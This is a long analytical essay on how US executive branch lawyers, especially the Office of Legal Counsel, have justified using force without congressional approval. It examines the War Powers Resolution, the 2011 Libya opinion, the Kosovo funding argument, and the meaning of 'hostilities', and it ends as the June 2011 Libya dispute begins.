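# US executive branch legal opinions on using force without congressional approval

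## Who may take the United States to war, and who interprets the rules

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces, but presidents have often used force abroad without a vote in Congress. They turn to executive branch lawyers for legal justification, above all to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Since 2011, executive branch lawyers have defended air strikes in Libya and Syria, a multiyear campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), attacks on boats that the government accused of carrying drugs, the capture of Venezuela's head of state and a war with Iran, all without a new vote in Congress. Courts have mostly stayed out of these disputes. Much of the working law of war powers therefore consists of opinions that the president's own lawyers wrote and their successors cite as precedent.

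### What the Constitution gives to each branch

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) summarizes the military powers that Article I of the Constitution gives Congress. Congress may "declare War," "raise and support Armies" and "provide and maintain a Navy," and it controls the appropriations on which any operation depends. Funding prohibitions that Congress began to enact in 1973 forced President Richard Nixon's administration to stop bombing Cambodia, according to *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), an article by two former executive branch lawyers on the national security law website Just Security.

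Article II contains much less on the subject. It vests "the executive Power" in the president and makes the president commander in chief. Lawyers use "Article II authority" to mean any power to use force that a president can claim directly from those words, without a statute.

The long-running dispute is over how far that authority reaches. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Flawed War Powers Report on Iran* says the framers wanted a president to be able to repel a sudden attack alone, but otherwise left the decision to a legislature because a large deliberative body is slower to go to war than one person. OLC reads the Constitution's text together with a "historical gloss," an idea it takes from Supreme Court opinions. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1952 that a long-standing presidential practice that Congress knows of and never questions can become part of what "executive Power"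 means. OLC's lawyers cite past presidential uses of force, including the bombing of Libya in 1986, the intervention in Panama in 1989, the sending of troops to Somalia in 1992, the air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, and many older cases.

Each time a president acts without a vote and meets no effective resistance, the next president's lawyers gain another example to support an argument of this kind. The argument also requires OLC to treat Congress's inaction as agreement. Anderson (2026) points out in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that scholars have seriously questioned both OLC's history and its way of measuring acquiescence. OLC concedes some limits. Its Libya opinion describes the president's power as existing "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it," and its lawyers accept that a large enough planned conflict may need approval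 in advance.

According to PolitiFact, Congress in recent decades has usually consented to force through an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a statute that approves force without declaring war. Presidents have interpreted the 2001 AUMF, which Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks, more broadly than any other.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, the attorney general advises the president and the executive agencies on questions of law, and has delegated that work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), David Barron, then OLC's acting head, told the staff that their core function was to give "controlling advice" to executive branch officials. Officials are expected to follow that advice even if their own department would have preferred a different answer.

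Requests for OLC opinions come from the White House counsel, the attorney general and the agencies. Only the agencies normally have to send their own legal analysis with the question. The Libya opinion went to the attorney general, while OLC addressed its memos on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and on Venezuela in 2025 to the legal adviser of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Under Barron's memo, if the president cannot freely dismiss an agency's head, the agency must promise in writing to obey an opinion before OLC will write it. This rule suggests that OLC opinions ordinarily bind agencies because the president controls his subordinates.

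Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) do not bind Congress, the courts or anyone else outside the executive branch. *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) states that the office's lawyers may advise only the executive branch. According to a Just Security article, neither Congress nor the courts have endorsed OLC's test for when a president may use force alone. Yet the same article describes OLC as "something of an internal Supreme Court." Barron explained in 2010 that because OLC often answers questions that courts are unlikely to reach, its advice "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law."

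OLC is only partly comparable to a court. Barron's rules require candid advice, even when it blocks what policymakers want, and forbid a mere "advocate's defense" of a plan. Under the same rules, the staff's job includes helping the president reach lawful objectives and suggesting a lawful alternative when the original proposal fails legal review. If two agencies disagree, each submits a memo and may answer the other's. The rules give Congress no such chance, even when the question concerns its own powers. Renan (2020), a Harvard law professor who once worked in the office, argues that legal review inside the executive branch has never been an external check on presidents and is "a tool of presidential administration itself." This argument is compatible with individual lawyers doing honest work. OLC does turn plans down, but the executive branch has written the body of law that OLC applies.

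Barron told OLC staff to give past opinions "great weight" and not to depart from them lightly, though the office can reconsider and withdraw an opinion. A memo about one small military operation can therefore support a larger operation decades later.

Many OLC opinions are never published. The office says it presumes that significant opinions should be published, and Barron thought prompt publication especially important when the executive branch disregards a statute as unconstitutional. But OLC consults the official who requested an opinion before publishing it, and it withholds opinions that would reveal classified information, expose internal deliberations or breach attorney-client confidentiality. Barron argued that without confidentiality, officials would stop seeking advice early, because OLC would publish its answer about every doubtful plan, including those they dropped because OLC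 objected. This concern is real, but it has less force once a president has carried out the plan in public. The Office of Legal Counsel's *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, a web page for documents outside its formal published series, describes the office's records as "generally privileged" and their release as discretionary.

Outsiders also tend to see OLC's reasoning only after force has been used, when a rebuttal can influence only the next case. OLC often gives its advice orally or by e-mail, particularly under pressure, and writes the formal opinion afterwards. Its lawyers generally avoid ruling on past conduct, but they may "memorialize" advice they gave before the event. The air strikes on Libya began on March 19, 2011, and the opinion justifying them is dated April 1. The memo on the strike that killed Soleimani in January 2020 is dated March 10, and OLC has released it only in part.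 OLC did write the Venezuela memo, dated December 23, 2025, before the operation.

### The War Powers Resolution, provision by provision

In November 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War, Congress tried to write its own rules by passing the *War Powers Resolution* over Nixon's veto. Despite its name, it is an ordinary law, a short statute of ten sections codified in title 50 of the United States Code beginning at section 1541.

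Section 1541(c) of the War Powers Resolution lists three situations in which a president may send forces into hostilities: after a declaration of war, under specific statutory authorization, or in a national emergency caused by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. Read literally, this rules out most of the operations on the Office of Legal Counsel's list. The office has never read it that way. It concluded in 1980, and repeated in 2011, that the passage is a statement of policy that does not legally bind the president. Some evidence from Congress supports this reading. The passage appears under the heading "Purpose and policy," and the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final text reported that the later sections do not depend on it. Critics answer that the word "only" in the passage makes it hard to read the three situations as mere examples, and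 that Congress was stating what it took the Constitution to mean.

The reporting duty in section 1543 has clearer edges. Unless Congress has declared war, the president must report to both houses in writing within 48 hours in any of these cases:

- US forces enter hostilities, or a situation where the circumstances clearly point to imminent hostilities.
- Forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, apart from deployments for purposes such as supply or training.
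- The president substantially enlarges a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

The report must state the reasons for the action, its legal authority, and its estimated scope and duration. Further reports must follow at least every six months while the forces remain engaged.

Entry into actual or imminent hostilities also starts a 60-day clock under section 1544(b). The president must end the use of force when the time is up unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation, extended the period by law, or is physically unable to meet because of an attack on the United States. The period runs from the day the president submits the report or the day it was due, whichever comes first, so a president can't delay the deadline by failing to report. In 2026, for example, hostilities with Iran began on February 28, and a report was due by March 2. The Standard's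 *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution* gives the deadline as May 1, sixty days after the report was due.

The president can add up to 30 days to the 60-day limit by certifying in writing that the safety of US forces makes the extension unavoidable. Congress granted the extra time for withdrawing troops safely and gave no general permission to keep fighting, so the common description of the limit as "60 or 90 days" is a little misleading.

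All of this depends on the word "hostilities," which Congress did not define. Executive branch lawyers have read the word much more narrowly than the House committee that chose it. Under a narrow enough reading, the reporting duty for hostilities does not apply and the clock does not start.

Section 1547 sets rules for interpreting the rest of the statute. Nobody may infer permission for hostilities from a budget or a treaty; the authorizing law has to grant it specifically. Under section 1547(d), the statute is not meant to alter the constitutional authority of Congress or the president, and it gives the president no power to use force that he would not have without it.

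OLC cites the first half of that clause to show that the three situations in section 1541(c) cannot have narrowed the president's constitutional power. Critics cite the second half against the common belief that the statute lets every president wage war for 60 days without congressional approval. OLC accepts that the statute grants no authority, but it wrote in 1994 and again in 2011 that a rule requiring a report after 48 hours and an end to hostilities after 60 days "makes sense only if" presidents may start hostilities on their own.

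The timetable only weakly supports this inference, because it makes equally good sense if Congress was thinking of a president responding to a sudden attack, the one case in section 1541(c) that needs no prior vote. Just Security reads the timetable this way, as a time limit even on defensive action. The text fits both readings because Congress applied the timetable to hostilities of every kind.

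### The concurrent resolution and *INS v. Chadha*

Congress did not want to wait 60 days to end unauthorized hostilities, so section 1544(c) requires the president to remove forces at any time if Congress so directs by concurrent resolution. A simple majority in each house would be enough, because a concurrent resolution does not go to the president for signature or veto.

The Supreme Court cast doubt on the device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down part of an immigration law that let one house of Congress overturn the attorney general's decision to let a deportable person stay. The Court held that Congress must legislate if it wants to change people's legal rights or duties, and that legislation requires "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President." A concurrent resolution under section 1544(c) passes both houses but is not presented to the president.

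Whether *Chadha* applies to war powers is unsettled, and no court has ruled on section 1544(c). Law professor Michael Glennon, whose argument Just Security reports, thinks the Court could treat war differently because Congress is exercising a power the Constitution expressly gives it. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, takes the conventional view that the provision is probably unconstitutional.

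The question went untested for half a century. The House passed concurrent resolutions on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but the Senate took up none of them, in two cases apparently because the drafters had used a verb other than "remove." The U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), which directs the president to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran and cites the 1973 provision by number, was the first such resolution to pass both chambers. The House passed it by 215 to 208 and the Senate, on June 23, by 50 to 48, according to Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*.

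President Donald Trump did not comply. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that a White House official told reporters the vote had "no significance" and that there were no hostilities left to end because a ceasefire had begun on April 7. Anderson had argued two weeks before the Senate vote that such a resolution matters even without the force of law. OLC's historical gloss rests on Congress's acquiescence, and a majority vote in both houses against a war is hard to describe as acquiescence. The argument is good, but it needs a court or a future OLC willing to act on it.

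The legally secure way for Congress to stop a war is a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill and has the force of law once enacted. After *Chadha*, Congress created a fast procedure for such measures, in the Senate only, that lets senators force a vote without the 60 votes they normally need to end debate. But a president who has started a war will usually veto a measure to stop it, so Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to prevail. With every member voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto and let an unauthorized war continue.

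Congress has sent a president such a resolution twice, on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020. Trump vetoed both. No war powers resolution has ever overcome a veto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anderson (2026) writes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that Democrats will control both houses from January, after the November 2026 midterm elections, but will fall far short of the votes needed for an override. In practice, opponents of a war now need a supermajority to stop it, whereas the framers' arrangement required the president to win a majority for it.

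### The claims a president can make

With Congress in that position, the legal argument for acting without a vote matters a great deal. Executive branch lawyers have relied on three claims, sometimes using more than one for the same operation.

The broadest legal argument for using force without congressional approval is that the president's Article II authority suffices. To assess this argument, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) considers whether the operation serves important national interests and whether it stays short of "war in the constitutional sense," meaning a conflict whose expected nature, scope and duration are large enough to require prior approval by Congress. If an operation meets both conditions, OLC considers it constitutional, but whether it complies with the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit is a separate question.

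If an operation lasts longer than 60 days, executive branch lawyers may claim that the time limit does not apply because US forces' actions do not amount to "hostilities" or because the hostilities have ended.

The remaining claim is that Congress has already approved, usually in an AUMF it passed years earlier against a different enemy. If that is right, it resolves both problems, since the clock does not apply to a president who has specific authorization.

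President Barack Obama's administration relied on Article II to begin air strikes in Libya in March 2011, and by June it needed a narrow reading of "hostilities" to continue them.

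## Libya, March 2011: the opinion that air strikes were not a war

Protests against Muammar Qadhafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in mid-February 2011, and he sent his forces against them. By early March he had lost much of the east, including Benghazi. On March 17, as his troops prepared to retake the city, he promised on the radio to show "no mercy and no pity" to anyone who kept resisting. Later that day the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It imposed a no-fly zone and authorized member states to use force to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation.

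President Obama consulted congressional leaders on March 18 but did not ask for a vote. US forces began striking air defenses and military airfields the next afternoon. On March 21, he reported to Congress within the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline, citing his power over foreign relations and his authority as "Commander in Chief and Chief Executive." By March 31, the United States had handed responsibility for the operation to NATO. On April 1, Caroline Krass, the principal deputy at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), signed the opinion recording the office's earlier advice.

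Krass asked whether the operation served important national interests and whether it would be a war in the constitutional sense, the same two-part test that OLC later applied to operations in Syria and Venezuela. She drew both parts from earlier opinions in which OLC had approved sending troops to Somalia, which had no working government, to guard food deliveries, to Haiti at the invitation of its legitimate government, and to Bosnia at the invitation of the warring parties. None of these operations involved bombing a country against its government's will, so Krass had to extend the earlier reasoning to cover Libya.

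### Which national interests are enough

OLC's lawyers often quote Attorney General Robert Jackson's 1941 statement that presidents may send forces abroad to protect "American lives or property or American interests." Jackson was writing about training British pilots in the United States. "American interests" can cover almost anything, and from 1992 onward OLC decided case by case which interests counted.

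In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush was about to send troops to Somalia, where armed bands were stealing food meant for famine victims. Timothy Flanigan of the Justice Department's OLC wrote in *Authority to Use United States Military Forces in Somalia* (1992) that protecting Americans was at the core of the president's power. Americans were already in the country, working for relief agencies and flying in supplies. Flanigan added that the president could also act to protect Somalis and other foreigners and to maintain the Security Council's credibility. He supported the Security Council argument with a 1950 State Department memorandum defending President Harry Truman's decision to fight in Korea without a vote in Congress.

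Three years later, the Office of Legal Counsel no longer cited the protection of Americans. In *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995), Walter Dellinger, then head of the office, relied on cooperation with NATO, the danger that a renewed war would spread through Europe, and once more the Security Council's credibility.

Jack Goldsmith returned to the protection of American citizens in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Deployment of United States Armed Forces to Haiti* (2004), which he wrote after a rebellion had driven out Haiti's president. About 15,000 US citizens had registered with the embassy there. He also cited the credibility of the United Nations and regional stability, since earlier unrest in Haiti had sent refugees toward the United States. Dellinger had added less to the list of interests in the office's earlier opinion, *Deployment of United States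 Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994). He quoted President Bill Clinton's reasons, such as stopping atrocities and securing US borders, without asking whether they were sufficient.

For Libya, Krass found two interests that together were enough to justify acting without Congress: regional stability and the Security Council's credibility. Refugees were crossing into Egypt and Tunisia, where transitions to democracy were fragile, and other rulers might conclude from a massacre that violence works. Clinton had justified the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 on similar grounds. Qadhafi had also ignored the Security Council's demand for a ceasefire, and Obama had argued that inaction would reduce the council's resolutions to "empty words." Krass noted that self-defense is "by no means the only basis" for acting without Congress. The law professor Robert Chesney, in a summary published by Georgetown Law,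 found it unclear whether preventing an atrocity would have been enough on its own.

This part of the test excludes very little. Krass asked only whether the president "could reasonably determine" that the interests were important, and most serious conflicts produce refugees and some risk of spreading. Haiti's refugees had affected the United States more directly, because they were heading for Florida. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said on television on March 27 that he did not consider Libya a vital US interest. His remark did not contradict the opinion, since OLC requires only an important interest, but it suggests how easily that requirement can be met.

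The law professor Michael Glennon objected most strongly to the Security Council interest. He read *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) as holding that the UN Charter has no domestic legal force of its own, so a resolution adopted under it cannot enlarge the president's power to make war. Krass's answer was that the resolution was neither necessary nor sufficient, only something a president may weigh when judging where US interests lie.

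Her answer is sound but leaves a circularity. The executive branch casts the US vote in the Security Council, and the president can then cite the resolution it helped pass as a reason to act without Congress. Bradley and Galbraith (2016) argue that international law has helped justify the growth of unilateral war powers more generally.

### When force becomes war

Krass acknowledged the need for a congressional vote before a war only as "one possible constitutionally based limit" on the president's power. She wrote that generally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" will count as war, typically ones that expose US personnel to significant risk for a long time.

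To decide whether an operation is war, Krass looked at its anticipated "nature, scope, and duration," a phrase from Dellinger's 1994 opinion on Haiti. Clinton had planned to send up to 20,000 troops to remove the military leaders who had displaced the elected government. Paratroopers were loading for the invasion when former president Jimmy Carter and two colleagues negotiated the leaders' departure, and the troops went in under that agreement. Dellinger wrote to four senators that even the invasion as planned would not have been a war. He and Krass between them used these factors:

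| Factor | Earlier opinion | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | Bosnia, 1995: "more problematic" than air or naval forces | None, except possibly for search and rescue |
| Difficulty of withdrawal, and escalation risk | Bosnia, 1995: once troops are in a conflict, Congress may have no real choice left | Avoided, because the United States would use only air strikes and support missions |
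| Casualties | Haiti, 1994: little risk that US forces would "suffer or inflict" many | Little risk to US forces |
| Aims | Bosnia, 1995: no conquest, occupation or change of regime | Protection of civilians, with no conquest or occupation; regime change not a military goal |
| Preparatory bombardment | Haiti, 1994: absent, and an example of extreme force | No bombing ahead of a ground invasion |
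| Consent | Haiti, 1994, and Bosnia, 1995: a legitimate government or the warring parties had invited the troops | Not discussed |

Krass then compared the scale of the operation with earlier ones, against which a short air campaign over Libya looked modest. OLC had decided that neither sending 20,000 troops to Haiti nor sending about 20,000 to Bosnia amounted to war, and Dellinger had accepted in the Bosnia opinion that ground forces raise harder questions than aircraft. NATO had also carried out two bombing campaigns that Congress had not authorized in advance, one against Bosnian Serb forces for 17 days in 1995, in which US aircraft flew more than 2,300 sorties, and one against Yugoslavia for about two months in 1999.

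The differences between the opinions make the comparison less favorable. Dellinger gave "considerable weight" to consent in the Bosnia opinion and made it central to the Haiti opinion. Krass had no consent to rely on for Libya and left the factor out.

In deciding whether an operation was a war, Dellinger had considered the casualties that US forces might inflict. Krass quoted his sentence, but her own statement of the standard mentions only danger to US personnel, and she gave no estimate of Libyan deaths. By her standard, a country that attacks from beyond its enemy's reach will seldom be at war, however much it destroys. The Cato Institute's *Congress Surrenders the War Powers* similarly describes presidents as having assumed a de facto power to start wars in which they expect no American combat deaths.

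The meaning of preparatory bombardment changed in much the same way. Dellinger had mentioned it as an example of "extreme use of force" that the Haiti plan avoided. Krass took it to mean bombing that clears the way for an invasion, so a campaign of bombing alone did not count, because no invasion would follow.

Congress had also played a larger part in the 1994 reasoning. Dellinger justified the Haiti deployment by "a combination of three factors." The first was a provision in a defense spending law stating Congress's sense that the president needed no prior authorization if he first reported certain findings. The other two were compliance with the War Powers Resolution and the absence of "war." In *The President’s Constitutional Authority to Use Limited Military Force*, a defender of presidential power thought that the facts of the Haiti operation limited the precedent to small-scale interventions.

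The congressional factor had already weakened by 1995. Congress had stated its nonbinding view that none of the money in a defense spending law should pay for US troops to take part in a Bosnian peace settlement, and Dellinger put this in a footnote. For Libya, Krass had only a March 1 Senate resolution urging the Security Council to consider a no-fly zone. She mentioned it in her account of the facts but did not base any legal argument on it.

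Glennon considers the standard too elastic. He noted that US forces fired 160 Tomahawk missiles in the first round of strikes alone. He argues that every use of force has been limited in some way, even the Second World War, when the United States chose not to use chemical weapons against Germany and Japan. His criticism is a little unfair to OLC, whose factors do distinguish the Haiti landing from Vietnam. But Krass set no threshold for any factor and wrote that no single one is decisive, so a lawyer who wants to approve an operation can usually find several that support it.

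His criticism about risk is harder to answer. Krass wrote much more about the possible consequences of the United States staying out than about those of intervening. Qadhafi's government had been behind the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which killed 270 people, including 189 Americans, reportedly in revenge for the US air raid on Libya two years earlier. Krass listed that raid among her precedents for presidential power but did not mention the bombing. She treated escalation as a danger that comes with ground troops, so her analysis does not easily account for an enemy that can retaliate elsewhere, by terrorism or other means.

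Every part of the second half of the test also depends on what the president expects when he gives the order, and the president himself tells OLC what he expects. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser in 2011, had rejected this approach in a 1994 letter to OLC about Haiti, which Glennon quotes. Koh argued that the Constitution leaves Congress to determine for itself whether a planned deployment amounts to war.

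The Libya opinion relied on a forecast that became outdated. Krass left regime change out of the analysis because Obama had said that he would pursue Qadhafi's removal only by nonmilitary means. According to Ramsey's *Constitutional War Initiation and the Obama Presidency* (2016), US forces remained significantly involved until Qadhafi's overthrow in October. The opinion sets no point at which a president must return to Congress for approval if an operation grows beyond its original description.

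### The 60-day clock as evidence

Krass repeated OLC's 1994 inference that the War Powers Resolution's clock presupposes that the president can start hostilities alone. She also used the clock as a guide to the meaning of "war," arguing that by letting hostilities run for 60 or 90 days without its approval, Congress signaled that its approval matters most for "major, prolonged conflicts such as the wars in Vietnam and Korea."

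Glennon replied that the statute would read the same if Congress had taken no position on what presidents may do at the start of hostilities. Perhaps its sponsors had the votes in 1973 to limit unauthorized hostilities but not to prohibit them.

The Senate's version of the War Powers Resolution specified that a president could act alone to repel an attack, retaliate for one, or forestall an imminent one. The negotiators dropped that list. A footnote in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980) cites the scholar Louis Fisher's explanation that the two houses could not agree on the president's responsibilities under Article II and settled for procedural controls. If so, the resolution's 60-day clock resulted from a failure to agree and is weak evidence that Congress accepted a power to bomb Libya. Even on OLC's reading,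 the clock implies only that presidents may sometimes enter hostilities alone, and does not indicate for what purposes.

### Whether practice can settle the question

The argument therefore relies mostly on two centuries of practice. OLC has never relied heavily on the framers. It conceded in its 1980 opinion that early in the country's history one could perhaps have argued successfully that the framers meant presidents only to direct wars that Congress had declared. OLC considers later limits "a function of historical practice and the political relationship between the President and Congress."

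Michael Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, gave the originalist answer while the bombing was under way. In Opinio Juris' *Declaring War and Libya* (2011), he argued that the power to declare war is the power to begin one, and that presidents need no permission to respond when someone else has begun it. He thinks this accounts for essentially all significant presidential uses of force before 1900. When Andrew Jackson attacked Spanish posts in Florida without a vote in Congress, his defenders said that the Seminoles had struck first with Spanish support. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of the South because the Confederacy had started the war, and added that a president "has no power to initiate or declare a war."

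The Constitution's text gives presidents some support. The Heritage Foundation's *Declare War* explains that the Constitution elsewhere refers to "engaging in" and "levying" war, so "declare" may have been a deliberately narrower word. But according to Lebovic (2022), in *The Selling of a Precedent*, most constitutional scholars believe the framers gave Congress the decision to go to war. If they are right, OLC's argument depends on later practice having changed that.

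OLC can point to many examples of presidents using force without congressional authorization. In a 1990 case the Supreme Court counted more than 200 uses of US forces abroad, and a State Department lawyer had estimated in 1966 that presidents acted without express authorization in at least 125 instances. Many were small, such as the fights with pirates and clashes with cattle rustlers that Glennon mentions. Glennon also points out that Congress had authorized some of the supposed precedents, including the Barbary Wars, which OLC cited in 1980 as an early example of a president acting alone.

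How closely past cases resemble Libya matters more than how many there are, and Libya fits none of the categories that OLC itself identified in 1980. OLC then found strong historical support only for deployments that did not start hostilities and for rescue or retaliation operations. It also cited Korea as a precedent for defending an ally from invasion, and noted that the troops had stayed there only with Congress's approval.

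Cases from after 1980 are closer to Libya, though there are not many. Ramsey discusses sixteen post-Vietnam episodes and thinks as many as ten might count as responses to attacks on or threats to US citizens abroad. The closest match is the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Fisher calls Kosovo and Korea the only two "clearly unconstitutional wars" of the modern era, although Congress later voted money for the Kosovo campaign. Ramsey notes that the executive branch had seemed less sure the bombing was legal before Krass endorsed it.

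OLC has also changed how it treats its own precedents. Taylor noted in *The Haiti Precedent* that Dellinger's 1994 letter did not rely on the invasions of Grenada in 1983 or Panama in 1989. In 1995 Dellinger mentioned Panama and Korea in a footnote as examples of "far broader claims" that he did not need to consider. In 2011 Krass included Panama in an ordinary list of precedents.

To support air strikes on a government that was fighting back, the Libya opinion also quotes Dellinger's line that a "pattern of executive conduct" over many decades is evidence of "broad constitutional power." Dellinger's own examples were deployments that foreign governments had invited, such as the marines in Nicaragua under President Taft and the garrisons that Franklin Roosevelt sent to Greenland and Iceland.

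Congress has also not clearly acquiesced in presidents using force without its approval. Justice Frankfurter's test, quoted in a *Lawfare* book review, requires a practice that is "systematic, unbroken" and "never before questioned." Members of Congress have questioned this practice repeatedly, and in 1973 two-thirds of both houses passed the War Powers Resolution over a veto. Future officials of the Obama administration had also questioned it, including Obama himself, who told the *Boston Globe* in 2007 that a president could order an attack alone only to stop an actual or imminent threat to the nation. His change of mind does not make the later view wrong, but it is hard to call the power settled when the president who used it had earlier denied that it existed.

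In June 2011, according to the conservative website The Patriot Post, the House voted 268 to 145 for a resolution stating that Obama had not sought or received authorization for the Libya operation. It rejected a rival measure that would have directed him to withdraw, by 148 to 265. Critics can cite the first vote as evidence that the House objected, and OLC can cite the second as evidence that it acquiesced.

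Defenders of the opinion still have a serious case. Goldsmith agreed with its general thrust, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Justice Department Defends President Obama on Libya*. The Supreme Court does not always insist on Frankfurter's strict wording. Glennon's *The Executive's Misplaced Reliance on War Powers "Custom"* acknowledges that the Court heavily emphasized past practice in recent cases about recognizing foreign governments and making recess appointments, but disputes that the same reasoning works for war. Ramsey conceded in a later comment, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that without originalism the case against the president is "highly uncertain." Practice also gives some support to OLC's line between war and lesser force. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that every major US war of the preceding 60 years, from Vietnam to Iraq, rested on a statute.

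OLC's remaining argument is speed. In 1980 it traced the whole practice to the president's advantage in "situations calling for immediate action," and by March 17 Benghazi was a real emergency. Glennon answers that the emergency was foreseeable. He overstates the length of the Security Council's deliberations at five weeks, but its first resolution on Libya passed on February 26, 19 days before the second. The administration used that time to seek votes in the Security Council and could have sought them in Congress as well.

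Military operations that Congress never approved can show what presidents have been able to do, but they are evidence of what the Constitution means only if there is some sign that Congress agreed. For an operation like the one in Libya, those signs are few and mixed. The evidence is much better for rescues, responses to attacks, and deployments invited by the host country.

A power that rests on Congress's tolerance should end when Congress withdraws that tolerance, and OLC partly accepts this. Krass's opinion allowed for specific restrictions by Congress, and Dellinger had written in 1994 that Congress may regulate the president's use of troops abroad within constitutional limits. The 60-day clock appears to be such a restriction. OLC had found it constitutional in 1980, which Krass did not mention. Chesney noticed that she also did not address whether the operation would have to stop when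 the 60 days ran out. Counting from the president's report, they would run out on May 20.

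## Libya in June 2011 and the boat strikes of 2025: what counts as "hostilities"

A president who wants to keep fighting past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline without a vote can argue that the fighting does not amount to "hostilities." Obama's lawyers argued this about Libya in June 2011. In 2025, Trump's lawyers made a simpler, broader version of the argument about air strikes on boats.

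### From the House report to the 1975 letter

In its 1973 report, quoted in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee explained that a subcommittee had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was "somewhat broader in scope." "Hostilities" covered fighting that had begun and confrontations in which nobody had fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict." "Imminent hostilities" covered situations with a clear potential for either fighting or such a confrontation.

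Senator Jacob Javits, one of the statute's main sponsors, was less definite. When the vagueness of "hostilities" came up at a House hearing, he agreed that the word was fuzzy and added that "that decision would be for the President to make." Koh (2011) quoted this reply in *Libya and War Powers*, his Senate testimony for the Obama administration. In *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987), a federal judge wrote that Congress had deliberately left fixed legal standards out of the statute. The drafters thus chose a broad word and left it undefined. Javits's remark gives the president the first say in doubtful cases, but it is hard to believe he meant the final say, since the law's purpose was to limit presidents.

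In 1975, a House subcommittee asked President Gerald Ford's administration what it took "hostilities" to mean. The subcommittee was reviewing Ford's evacuations from Vietnam and Cambodia and his rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. Monroe Leigh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Martin Hoffmann, the Defense Department's general counsel, replied in June that "hostilities" meant a situation in which US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces." Hostilities were imminent, they wrote, if hostile fire posed a serious risk to US forces.

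This definition excludes a confrontation in which no shots are fired, which the House committee had counted as hostilities. Leigh and Hoffmann were writing about evacuations and a rescue, where it made sense to ask how much fire US troops had faced. Applied to bombing, the definition has an odd result, because an attack qualifies less clearly as "hostilities" when the other side is less able to shoot back.

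Later administrations kept the definition and added exceptions. In 1980 OLC wrote that "hostilities" did not necessarily cover "sporadic military or paramilitary attacks" on US forces stationed abroad. In 1983 the Reagan administration denied that marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although repeated attacks on their positions had killed four and wounded several dozen. In 1993, while US soldiers were fighting in Somalia, the State Department told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal after 60 days.

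Koh cited Lebanon and Somalia as evidence of settled practice. The executive branch set those precedents, and Congress did not always accept its position. In October 1983, Congress authorized the Lebanon deployment for 18 months in a law stating that the War Powers Resolution's provision on hostilities had applied there since August 29.

### Kosovo and the spending law

The 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days and was too large to fit any of these exceptions. By Koh's figures, NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties, the United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft, and US forces delivered over 23,000 weapons. Yugoslav air defenses fired more than 700 missiles at the attackers. President Clinton's 60-day limit expired on May 25, but the bombing continued until June 10.

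Congress had taken no consistent position. On April 28 the House voted 427 to 2 against declaring war and 290 to 139 against ordering a withdrawal. A resolution approving the air campaign then failed on a tie, 213 to 213. But in May both houses passed an emergency spending law with about $5 billion for the operation, and Clinton signed it four days before the deadline.

OLC relied on that law in an opinion of December 2000, eighteen months after the bombing stopped. Randolph Moss, who then headed the office, argued that Congress can approve a war by paying for it if its intention is clear, and that Congress knew in May 1999 that the money would keep the campaign going. Section 1547, however, bars inferring authorization from a spending law. Moss answered that the Congress of 1973 could not bind a later one. In his view, section 1547 sets only a background assumption, which a later Congress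 can displace without using any particular words.

The general principle is sound, since any Congress can amend or override an earlier statute, but it is hard to apply to Kosovo. The House had tied only weeks before on whether to authorize the air war, and members may vote to supply pilots already in combat without approving of the war. Section 1547 was meant to prevent authorization from being inferred from funding in this way. Members of Congress who sued over the missed deadline never got a ruling on it, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that they had no standing.

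Moss did not deny in his opinion that the bombing was hostilities, so he needed a statute to authorize it. But in 2011 the Obama administration paid for the Libya operation out of the existing defense budget, and Congress passed no law that the administration's lawyers could treat as consent.

### A dispute among the president's lawyers

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit for Libya expired on May 20, 2011, while US drones were still firing missiles. On June 15 the White House told Congress that the operation could continue because it no longer involved the kind of hostilities the resolution meant.

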